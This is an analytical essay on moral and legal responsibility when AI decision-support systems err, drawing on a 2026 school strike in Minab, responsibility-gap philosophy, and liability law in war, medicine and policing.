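### Is a second system an independent check?

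Suppose a human reviewer misses 70% of mislabelled buildings and a new AI check misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent, 14% of the mislabelled buildings will get past both. But if the reviewer also misses every building the AI check misses, 20% will get past both, the same as with the AI check alone.

Engineers have known for decades that separately built systems tend to fail on the same cases. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers or teams write the same program separately and ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Elliot Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models in 2025. When two models both got a question wrong on one widely used set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues used a model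 from a different family to audit their own AI agents, but warn that the auditing model and the agents may have made similar errors.

For Central Command, a check's sources probably matter more than who built it. Two excellent programs using the same old database would both have classified the Minab school as a military site. The correct information existed elsewhere, including in an analyst's note that never reached that database. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope for automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps. A public map is a more independent source than another military file, though it can be wrong or incomplete, and an enemy could label a barracks as a school.

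The command could test whether the reviewer and the software make mistakes independently by planting mislabelled buildings among its proposed targets and counting how many get past the reviewer, the software and both. It should hide the software's result from some reviewers, because an officer who sees "no anomalies found" may stop looking, and adding a good software check could then make the human check worse.

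False alarms are the other danger. Suppose one in 1,000 of 13,000 targets is a mislabelled civilian building, and the software flags 90% of these buildings but also 5% of the correctly labelled targets. It would find about 12 of the 13 buildings but raise some 660 flags in all, so fewer than one flag in fifty would be right. Officers in a hurry would soon learn to dismiss the flags, and commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence before Minab. Yet checking every flag for half an hour would take about 330 hours, which ten people could complete in a week. That would be little work to spare 12 civilian buildings, provided that a strike cannot go ahead until someone has answered the flag.

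Even then, the mistake would remain in the records because Maven cannot correct the military's official intelligence databases. A flagged school stays listed as a base until a person changes the entry, and the next planner to use the database may find the same error.

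## Does delegation leave nobody morally responsible?

Even with good checks, some mistakes will get through and people will die, and their relatives will want to know whose fault it was. Some philosophers think that nobody may be at fault when software has made enough of the decision. Others worry that everyone will blame the person who clicked "approve", even if she could not have known better. Both groups are asking who deserves blame, and a court deciding who must pay or go to prison may reach a different answer.

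### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004. His paper *The responsibility gap* starts with ordinary objects. If a man uses a candle properly and burns down his house, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode. A machine's operating manual, whether written or understood, describes to the operator what the machine will do. This transfers control, and with it responsibility, from the manufacturer to the operator.

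Machines that learn make it harder to hold the operator or the manufacturer responsible. Matthias imagines lifts that learn the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The operator gave no wrong command. The manufacturer did not program the behaviour and could not have found it by inspecting the software, because a neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights rather than readable rules. A system that learns by trial and error while in use must also make some errors to improve.

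In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Sparrow argues that its programmers are not to blame if they warned the army of the risk, or if the machine has learned to make choices they could not predict, just as parents are not to blame for what their adult children do. The commander who sent the aircraft did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that people took seriously. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their officers' control but too immature to be responsible for what they do.

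The argument has four steps:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. Nobody who designs, deploys or operates a learning system can foresee and control what it will do in each case.
3. The system itself cannot deserve blame.
4. Therefore, when it causes harm, there may be nobody who deserves blame.

Sparrow adds that a war is just only if someone can be responsible for each death in it, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. Matthias thinks that society cannot do without learning machines, and that morality and law will therefore have to adapt to the responsibility gap.

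Step 2 demands more foresight than blame normally requires. A drunk driver is to blame for hitting a pedestrian even though he could not foresee which one he would hit, because he knew that driving drunk was dangerous. Matthias considers a version of this point in a footnote, where he writes that even if 97% of lifts run almost perfectly, this is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to settle who is responsible. But an error rate is often what a person needs to know when deciding whether to use a machine. An army that knows one name in ten on a target list is wrong can foresee that it will kill some of the wrong people, even if it cannot foresee which ones.

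### When a person approves each act

Decision support leaves each decision to a person, but that may not solve the problem of who is responsible. Sparrow agrees that human approval would help for a while, though he expected armies to abandon it as combat got faster. He also argues that the problem returns when the person depends on a machine's judgement. If a fighter pilot's display wrongly marks an aircraft as friend or foe, for example, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible for firing. Matthias dismisses human checking for a different reason. His example is cancer-detection software, which hospitals would use where they have no expert, so requiring an expert to confirm each result would defeat its purpose.

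An approver has control in the sense that nothing happens without her, but she may lack knowledge. Ignorance excuses people only if it is not their own fault, so a doctor who never opened the scan cannot plead ignorance of what it showed. Someone who had no means of finding out has a much better excuse. Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) gives the example of targeting software that mistakes a hospital for a command centre. The analyst cannot see the millions of data points behind the recommendation, and the programmer wrote the code months or years earlier. The article argues that placing the whole burden on the final operator ignores that she cannot exercise real agency without the time or information to contest the advice.

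However, she usually knows that she cannot check the recommendations. If she approves hundreds of them anyway, she can foresee that some will be wrong, and she may deserve blame for carrying on without telling anyone. How much blame depends on what would have happened to her if she had refused and whether refusing would have changed anything. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes a related dilemma for designers. Software that blocks every option it classifies as unsafe may prevent accidents, but if it leaves the overseer only one option, her choice no longer affects the outcome, and she may be there only to take the blame.

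The argument that delegation leaves nobody morally responsible applies only partly to decision support. The person approving a recommendation often lacks knowledge, but usually someone above her could have given her more time or better information.

### Known risks and careful people

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), the philosopher Peter Königs doubts that the gap matters much. He describes an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate what could go wrong, and it injures bystanders. She could not have predicted its exact behaviour, but she is plainly to blame because she was negligent. The same goes for anyone who uses such a system recklessly or to cause harm. A gap can therefore open only when everyone involved has taken proper care. Königs challenges those who believe in gaps to name behaviour that would be blameworthy with an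 ordinary machine but becomes blameless because the machine is autonomous.

Königs's argument largely answers the worry that responsibility gaps would encourage carelessness. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, fear that people who can legitimately avoid blame will make less effort to prevent harm. If Königs is right, careless people cannot legitimately avoid blame. He also suggests that it may be fair to make people pay for damage they caused even if they do not deserve blame.

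His reply depends on knowing what proper care is. Some of the critics whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call "deflationists" compare AI to bridges, which society accepts will occasionally collapse even when the engineers did everything they reasonably could. But engineers have long-established standards for bridges, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that the dispute is about whether anyone can set comparable standards for AI. For example, no army has published how long an officer must spend on a recommended target. That makes it harder to say who was careless, although a commander who has never asked how often his software is wrong falls short of any plausible standard.

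Champagne replies in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that nobody can coherently accept that a responsibility gap exists and be indifferent to it, just as there cannot be a calamity that bothers no one. The dispute is partly about words, because Königs defines a gap as an absence of responsibility caused by a machine's autonomy. He grants that if the definition required the absence to be a problem, he would deny that gaps exist. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, see in this dispute an older disagreement about how much weight a theory of responsibility should give to attitudes such as resentment. A widow may resent her husband's death even if everyone was careful, but on Königs's view she has suffered a terrible accident and nobody owes her an admission of fault.

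### Accepting responsibility in advance

Someone could also volunteer to take responsibility. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machines do. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether people can take on responsibility for harm simply by saying that they do.

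A promise to take full responsibility can create duties. A general who has made one owes the victims' families an explanation, and she has a strong reason to test the software before using it. Because she volunteered, the arrangement is also less unfair to her than it would be to an officer who had no choice. But the promise does not make her guilty of something she could not have prevented. Its value also depends on someone being able to enforce it, since she could otherwise say "I take full responsibility" and then retire as normal, with no penalty.

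### Many hands

Large organisations had this difficulty long before AI. When hundreds of officials each contribute a little to a bad outcome, it can be hard to find one who deserves blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980.

Part of the difficulty comes from treating blame as a fixed quantity that people have to share. If two officers could each have stopped a strike with a phone call and neither bothered, both deserve full blame. It is harder to assign blame for a death that results from ten people's lapses, each so small that it deserves only a reprimand. Each person may have done something slightly wrong without any of them deserving blame for the death.

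Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that armies can solve the problem within the chain of command, which already divides responsibility between ranks. This works well for officers but less well for a software company's engineers, who are outside the chain of command and may never learn what became of their work.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that the debate has run together four separate gaps, which do not all require a machine that learns.

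| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | A crash involving an automated car that nobody could individually have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own decisions to others | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis made with AI |
| Public accountability | Officials who explain decisions to the public | A government that relies on a private company's software and cannot say how it works |
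| Active responsibility | People who know it is their duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to do so | A manager who looks only at a product's technical benefits |

One gap can exist without the others. Matthias's argument about learning machines hardly applies to VioGén, whose designers know how much each answer counts. But because the weights are secret, the family of a murdered woman cannot find out why she scored "low". Publishing the weights would largely fix that, but it would not settle whether any officer deserved blame for her death. Similarly, making a model easier to explain does not give anyone a motive to ask for the explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want designers to address all four gaps together by building systems for meaningful human control.

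### Gaps that might be welcome

The legal scholar John Danaher (2022) goes further than Königs. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, he argues that people should sometimes be glad that nobody is responsible. He is thinking of choices in which every option violates a serious obligation. For example, a doctor may be able to save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, as happened when ventilators ran short early in the Covid-19 pandemic. She can persuade herself that the choice was easy, which is dishonest. She can make it and live with the guilt, and other people may punish her for it. She can pass it to someone else, who then has to bear the guilt. A machine could make the choice without suffering, but Danaher thinks this relieves the doctor only if nobody traces the responsibility back to her.

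The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci disagrees that delegation has this effect. If a hospital's managers would have been responsible for dividing up its budget themselves, he sees no reason why handing the task to a machine should make them less responsible. Danaher replies that choosing a good decision-maker can be blameless even when the decision leaves someone worse off, as when two farmers submit a dispute to an arbitrator. He also thinks much of the blame people attach to tragic choices was never fair.

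His argument is persuasive for a narrow group of cases. He limits it to tragic choices and reliable systems, and warns that people who delegate too often may lose the ability to make moral decisions. A hospital could also use a machine to hide a choice that its managers should defend openly. Most of the failures in policing, medicine and war did not involve tragic choices. Central Command faced no dilemma over the school in Minab, and a responsibility gap that hides who failed to correct a record has no benefit.

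### The moral crumple zone

In practice, the public rarely concludes that nobody was to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that operators get blamed for machines they barely controlled. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

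One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators, misled by the readings they did have, shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged filter that started the trouble but had kept the reactor running.

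Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, leaving the pilots in control, and one of them had pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped its stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this plane. Much of the American coverage focused on the pilots' confusion.

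Elish does not claim that these operators did nothing wrong. She writes that the Air France pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. But she argues that the people who designed the display, postponed the repair or trained pilots mostly to watch a computer had at least as much influence over the outcome as the operators did, and received less of the blame. Operators do not always get the blame. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, newspapers blamed the computer. Its operators had no way of seeing the fault, and investigators had spent months on the case before it became public. She therefore expects crumple zones to form mostly in the first days after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated.

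Some experimental evidence supports this. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) reports that when a person and an AI were jointly responsible, people assigned more of the responsibility to the person, even when they were that person. This is partly reasonable, because a machine cannot deserve blame if step 3 of the gap argument is right. But comparing only the operator and the machine leaves out the manager who decided how they would work together.

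A responsibility gap and a moral crumple zone can occur in the same case. Sparrow foresaw this in 2007, when he wrote that an army could always hold the commanding officer responsible for an autonomous weapon, but only by risking a serious injustice to that officer.

### Under two minutes per target

In a hypothetical case, a captain has to review 250 targets proposed by software in an eight-hour shift, which gives her 1 minute 55 seconds for each. Her colonel set the pace. Checking an old record properly takes 20 minutes, so she can properly check only about twelve targets, even if she gives the rest one minute each. She approves a strike on a building that the database lists as a barracks. The building has been a clinic for six years, and the strike kills eleven people. The official who keeps the database had received a report of the change but had not entered it. The vendor had told the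 army that its software does not verify the records it uses.

| | Responsibility gap (Matthias, Sparrow) | Known risks (Königs) | Moral crumple zone (Elish) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | Controlled the approval but may have lacked the knowledge that blame requires | To blame only if careless with the time she had | Likely to get most of the blame, as the person nearest the strike |
| Colonel | Could not predict this particular error | To blame if he should have known that the pace prevented checking | Had more control than the captain but may attract less attention |
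| Database keeper | Not excused, because no machine made the error | To blame if he could have entered the report | Easy to overlook, because he was far from the strike |
| Vendor | Not to blame for a limitation it disclosed | To blame if it skipped reasonable tests or hid faults | Benefits if the inquiry blames "human error" |

The colonel seems the most blameworthy. The building could not move, and eleven reviewers could have given all 250 targets 20 minutes each in a single shift. He did not know that this building was a clinic, but he could foresee that a captain working at this speed would miss some mistakes. If he had been facing rocket launchers about to fire, the pace might have been justified, and the deaths would be closer to an accident. If a general had ordered the pace over his objections, much of the blame would shift to the general.

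How much blame the captain deserves depends on details that a news report would probably omit. If her screen showed that the record was nine years old, she should have included this target among the twelve she checked, unless most of the records were that old and she had no reason to single it out. She deserves much less blame if she told the colonel she could not check targets at this speed and he ordered her to continue than if she said nothing for months.

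The keeper's excuse depends on his workload. If he had 5,000 reports waiting and no staff, whoever refused him staff shares the blame. The warning protects the vendor up to a point, since the army knew about the limitation. But it counts for less if the vendor sold the software on the promise that one person could do the work of fifty. Ringquist and Thompson adapt the trolley problem, in which a person must choose whether a runaway trolley kills five people or one. They argue that someone who designs an AI to make that choice is still morally responsible for who gets run over.

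Danaher's argument excuses none of the four, because nobody had to make a tragic choice about whether to bomb a clinic. Each of them could probably have prevented the deaths, so several people are to blame and there is no gap in culpability. There may well be a gap in active responsibility, if each assumed that one of the others was checking.

### Does accurate delegation still wrong people?

Some people would object to letting software decide who dies even if it never made such mistakes. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that research on oversight usually concentrates on the professional who uses the system and neglects the person the decision affects. That person might complain that nobody can give her reasons for the decision, or that the software that made it does not understand what a death means.

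Sparrow makes a version of the complaint about reasons in his 2007 paper. He writes that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why that person acted, and that killing enemies without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow 2016) develops the idea that using such weapons fails to respect the people they kill. The complaint about understanding is closer to Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser's argument that moral reasoning cannot be reduced to code and that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* summarises and rejects their argument.

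A person using decision support can supply both the reasons and the understanding, if she has them. The captain could tell a dead patient's family only that the system listed the building and that she saw nothing wrong in the time she had. This would not satisfy them, nor would it satisfy a dead soldier's family if the building had been a barracks.

Defenders of delegation can reply that impersonal rules already decide who lives. When a health service offers cancer screening only above a certain age, some younger people will predictably die of cancers it could have found. Danaher mentions three sailors on a sinking raft that can carry only two. Many people would consider it fair to draw lots, even though this leaves the decision to a process that cannot understand death. An artillery shell cannot understand death either, and *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response to Sparrow's paper of the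 same name, denies that there is a real moral distinction between autonomous weapons and those that armies already accept.

These examples are a good answer to the complaint about understanding, but a weaker one to the complaint about reasons. An official can state and defend the age limit for screening, and a patient can argue that it is too high. She cannot challenge a secret formula in this way, or a model whose workings nobody can put into words.

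The comparison also fits triage better than war. When there are too few ventilators, someone will go without under any rule, so the most anyone can ask for is a fair one. No such shortage forces an attacker to bomb someone, and drawing lots to decide whom to bomb would be monstrous. An attacker needs a reason specific to the target, and a high score may show only that a man resembles known fighters. But human analysts also infer guilt from resemblance, for example by looking at whom a man phones, so the fault lies in accepting weak evidence, whether a person or a system assessed it.

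Königs thinks respect matters much less than survival. If an army had to choose between sending a message of respect and saving one life, he writes, it should obviously save the life, and it could honour the dead in other ways, such as monuments or a minute's silence. Monuments are a poor substitute for a reason why someone was killed, but he is right that most people would rather live than die respectfully. However, armies seldom have to choose between the two. An officer can use the most accurate software available and still write down, before each strike, why she believes the target is lawful and why the expected harm to the people nearby is acceptable. The captain, with 1 minute 55 seconds per target, would not have time to do this.

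## Who can be held to account in law?

A court could decide that the captain who approved the strike on the clinic committed no crime, but that her government still owes the families compensation. The law has separate tests for whether a state broke a rule, whether a person committed a crime and whether someone must pay for an injury. In war, all three start from what an attacker must do before firing.

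### What an attacker must do

The main written rules are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Article 57 requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and must not attack if that harm is likely to be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Amnesty International (2026) also lists a duty to warn civilians where feasible, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) lists a duty to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

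The United States never joined the Protocol. But according to Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross counts the duty of precaution as customary law, which binds states without a treaty, and the US does not dispute this.

No rule in the law of war bans AI as such, as Iran Chamber Society's *AI, International Law and the Minab Test* points out, but the general rules cover every means of fighting. These duties fall on the people who plan and decide, so an army cannot hand them over to a program.

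"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time. A Patriot crew with a minute to decide can feasibly check very little, while planners choosing a building to strike next month can check a great deal. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that when software helps to choose targets, the duty to verify must include making sure the software is accurate and reliable. It adds that there is no fixed list of measures, because each strike is different, but that a commander who relies on intelligence services remains responsible. This seems right, since an officer who uses a tool to verify a target needs some reason to trust it. At the least, someone in her army should know how often the tool is wrong about similar targets and how old its data are.

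Just Security explains that if there is doubt about whether a normally civilian building has a military use, the attacker must presume that it does not. That rule helps only when somebody has a doubt, and nobody will if a school appears on the screen as a barracks. If the software instead displays an 80% chance that the building is military, the officer does have a doubt, but the treaty does not specify how low the percentage must be for the presumption to apply.

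The test that weighs civilian harm against military advantage has little bearing on the Minab school, because it compares the harm and advantage that the attacker expects. Officers who mistook the school for a military building would have expected an advantage from hitting it, but no harm to schoolchildren. The legal argument is therefore mostly about whether the attackers did enough to verify the target.

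### States, individuals and commanders

Under the Hague Convention of 1907, which the United States joined, a state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation when it breaks the rules annexed to the convention. Nobody has to identify a guilty individual, so a state can break the law through many people's small lapses even if none of those people deserves punishment.

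Criminal liability depends on a particular person's state of mind. Someone who means to hit civilians acts intentionally. Someone who knowingly takes a substantial risk of hitting them without good reason is reckless, while someone who should have noticed the risk but did not is only negligent. An honest mistake about the facts is usually a defence. After the Second World War, an American tribunal acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway because he wrongly believed that a Soviet advance made it necessary.

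Courts disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that it was in 2003, when it convicted General Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo. The statute of the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, and most lawyers think this excludes recklessness.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of her subordinates' crimes. The prosecution must show that she knew about the crimes or, under the International Criminal Court's statute, should have known, and that she failed to do what she reasonably could to prevent or punish them.

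The doctrine of command responsibility does not fit machine errors well, because it requires a crime by a subordinate. Software cannot commit a crime, and an analyst who honestly trusted the software probably has not committed one either. A commander who approved the strike herself, or who knowingly ordered a pace that left no time for checking, could still be criminally liable for her own reckless decision.

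| | What someone must prove | Main obstacle after Minab |
|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The state's forces broke the law | No court clearly has authority to hear the case |
| Individual crime | A particular person acted with intention or, in some courts, recklessness | The Pentagon has not disclosed who knew what |
| Command responsibility | A subordinate committed a crime, and the commander failed to prevent or punish it | There may have been no crime by a subordinate |

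### The UN mission's case against the United States

On 17 September 2026, a fact-finding mission of the UN Human Rights Council reported that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States committed a war crime in Minab. The mission concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact", according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). This conclusion rules out a stray missile or collateral damage from the attack on the naval base next door. The mission also found that the building was clearly identifiable as a school, and Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that it found no evidence of military use.

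The mission decided that the Americans' failure to update the intelligence and confirm that the building was still a military objective went "beyond mere negligence" (quoted in Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*). It held that the United States had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and had acted recklessly. Because it treated recklessness as a form of wilfulness, it concluded that the strike amounted to the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

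"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a much lower standard than a criminal court needs to convict. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, and that the mission acknowledged in its finding that the evidence does not include any American response. The mission's report is not binding, though prosecutors could eventually use it.

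Several lawyers who do not defend the strike think the mission argued its case poorly. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, finds the report convincing on the Iranian government's crimes against its own people, but thinks it could have made a more convincing case against the United States. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) is harsher, although its author has "no doubt" that the United States committed war crimes during the conflict.

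There are at least two weak points, one of which is the choice of crime. An indiscriminate attack is typically one that the attacker does not aim at a specific military objective, or carries out with a weapon too crude to hit only that objective. Precise missiles aimed at one particular building do not seem to fit either description. It would be more natural to call the strike an attack on a civilian object, but then the mission would have had to deal more directly with the attackers' belief that the object was military.

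The other weak point is that the mission attributes awareness of the risk to "the US", whereas a criminal court must find that a particular person was aware of it. The analyst who noticed in 2019 that the building had changed did not order the strike, and whoever approved it may have seen only a military label. Their combined knowledge means the government ought to have known of the risk, but does not yet establish that any individual did know.

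CNN's report that senior commanders bypassed alerts about old intelligence could fill this gap. If the report is true and the alerts covered the school's file, specific people knew of a risk and chose to ignore it. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, argues that an unintended strike on a school may still be criminal if it resulted from recklessness.

The case that the United States broke the law is much stronger than the case that an individual committed a crime. *The Iranian School Strike* describes a breach of the duty of precaution as almost certain. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026) quotes Joseph Orenstein's view that failing to keep intelligence current before striking a fixed site in an area open to observation itself violates Article 57. Diane Marie Amann and Tom Dannenbaum usefully separate the two issues, examining whether the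 strike violated the law of war in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (2026) and American accountability in *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (2026).

### The American position

Shalev reports that Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In June, President Trump said that "nobody" had intentionally attacked a girls' school. That is very likely true, but it does not rule out recklessness, and a state can break its duty to verify targets without intending to attack a school.

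The Pentagon's response to the 2015 American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, suggests how it might treat Minab. Its investigators found that some of those involved had broken the law of war, but did not class this as a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The military disciplined about 16 people, and none faced criminal charges. However, an American court-martial can convict a soldier of dereliction of duty, or of manslaughter through gross carelessness, without proof of a war crime.

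There are few legal routes outside the American military. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court. Iran could accept the court's authority over crimes on its territory, but this would also expose its own officials to prosecution, and the same UN report accuses them of murder and torture. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice over the airliner that the Vincennes shot down, but it relied partly on a friendship treaty that the United States has since ended.

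Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that this body of law is not suited to giving the public quick answers after an attack that kills civilians. This was a fair warning in the days after the strike, because whether an attack is lawful depends on what the attackers knew at the time. Nine months later, the Pentagon has had time to find out what they knew, and its silence is now a larger obstacle to answering the public than the nature of the law.

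### Can trusting a system be reckless, or an excuse?

In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal treated wrong information as an excuse when it reviewed the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It thought that the aircrew bore no responsibility for being given the wrong target, and that it was inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had supplied the information. An officer whose software showed her an outdated label could make a similar defence.

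But the committee also wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating information about targets. It added that a few failures do not prove a system inadequate if precautions work in a very high percentage of cases. A commander could rely on this if she had tested her software and knew that it was nearly always right, but not if she had never asked how accurate it was.

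The host's introduction to Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, similarly appeals to overall results, calling the civilian toll "a remarkable testament" to American and Israeli efforts because it could have been higher. Overall results are relevant to whether an army's procedures were adequate, but they do not show that someone took feasible care over a particular building.

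High-volume targeting makes recklessness hard to define. Suppose a general knows that one entry in 1,000 on her target list is really a civilian building. Over several thousand strikes, she will very probably hit at least one. Yet each strike, taken alone, is 99.9% likely to be lawful. Criminal courts normally judge attacks one at a time, which helps her defence.

A small risk can still be reckless if there is no good reason to take it. If 150 people are inside the building, a one-in-1,000 chance of killing them all amounts to 0.15 expected deaths. That is a lot to risk to save ten minutes when the building cannot move, but very little if someone is about to launch rockets from its roof. The general's defence therefore depends less on the quality of the software than on how easily someone could have checked its answer.

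Trusting a system is most clearly reckless when a person has seen and ignored a specific warning, or knows that the system has never been properly tested. Trust comes closest to being an excuse when the system has performed well in tests, nothing on the screen suggests a problem and there is no time to check elsewhere. Most real approvals fall between these two cases. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* treats the status of targeting mistakes as central to the legal debate, so a commander cannot be sure in advance how a court would rule.

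### Doctors who follow or ignore AI advice

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence must normally show that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague, and that this caused the injury. The same test applies when the doctor uses AI. A doctor may be negligent for following AI advice that a competent colleague would have recognised as wrong, or for ignoring a warning that one would have checked.

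The law professors Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen pointed out in 2019 that liability law gives doctors a reason to be conservative. A doctor who sticks to standard treatment is mostly safe from liability, even if the AI correctly recommended something better, while one who departs from it on the AI's advice risks liability if the treatment turns out badly. The safest way for doctors to use the software is therefore to confirm what they already planned to do, which wastes much of its value.

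Jurors seem somewhat more lenient than this towards doctors who follow AI advice. In a 2021 experiment, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose and whose patient was then harmed. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably if he accepted the advice. When it recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose did not protect him in the same way.

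Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested the opposite mistake in 2025. Their 1,334 participants read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed version, 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI and 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, a difference that could be due to chance. The share was 73% when the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it.

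These participants did not hear expert witnesses or deliberate with other jurors, so the percentages do not reliably predict real verdicts. The direction of the effect is still worrying, because a jury sees only the case that went wrong. When Michigan researchers tested Epic's first sepsis model, 12% of its alarms were correct. A doctor who dismissed 100 of those alarms would have been right about 88 times, but a lawsuit would concern one of the other 12. Bernstein and colleagues found that telling participants how often the AI was wrong tended to make them more lenient. Hospitals that record their AI's error rates can therefore protect their staff as well as their patients.

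The standard of care also changes over time. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for losing barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though few tugs carried radios at the time. If trials continue to show that some alert systems save lives, a hospital may one day have to explain why it did not buy one. A hospital can already be liable for its employees' negligence, and possibly for its own if it installs software without testing it on local patients.

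Police face different rules. The European Court of Human Rights requires the authorities to act when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to someone's life. In *Kurt v. Austria* (2021), a domestic violence case, it held that they must assess the risk for themselves, proactively and comprehensively. A low VioGén rating should therefore not excuse a Spanish officer who has other evidence of danger. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that a woman whose husband had killed their three daughters had no constitutional right to have the police enforce her restraining order against him.

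### The maker's liability

The new EU Product Liability Directive will make European law much tougher on makers. It covers products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to show that the maker was careless. A maker can be liable for a bad update, or for failing to supply one that was needed for safety.

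The directive also makes these things easier to prove. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. When the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that she has shown to be likely. Another person's contribution to the harm, such as a doctor's careless approval, does not reduce what the maker owes her.

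A claimant may still lose because she cannot prove causation. Suppose that breast-screening software finds 80 of every 100 cancers, and then a faulty update reduces this to 70. The new version misses the 20 cancers that the old one missed, and ten more. A woman whose cancer it missed has only a one-in-three chance of being one of the ten. Courts usually require proof that the fault more likely than not caused the harm, so all 30 women could lose, although the update harmed ten of them. Running the old version on her scan could show whether it would have found her cancer, but only if someone has kept both the scan and the old software.

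Makers may also escape liability under the directive by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence. The directive covers commercial products, so it probably does not apply to VioGén, which the Spanish interior ministry runs. A woman's family would have to sue the state, as Stefany González Escarraman's family did successfully. The European Commission also withdrew a companion proposal that would have made negligence claims against users or makers easier.

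American vendors have more protection, some of it from contracts. In 2009 Ross Koppel and David Kreda described "hold harmless" clauses in hospital software contracts, which left doctors and hospitals to bear the cost of errors even when the vendor knew of a fault. The argument for such clauses was that a trained professional stood between the software and the patient. Patients can still sue the vendor because they never signed the contract, but the hospital may then have to reimburse the vendor. The EU directive does not let makers exclude their liability to injured people by contract.

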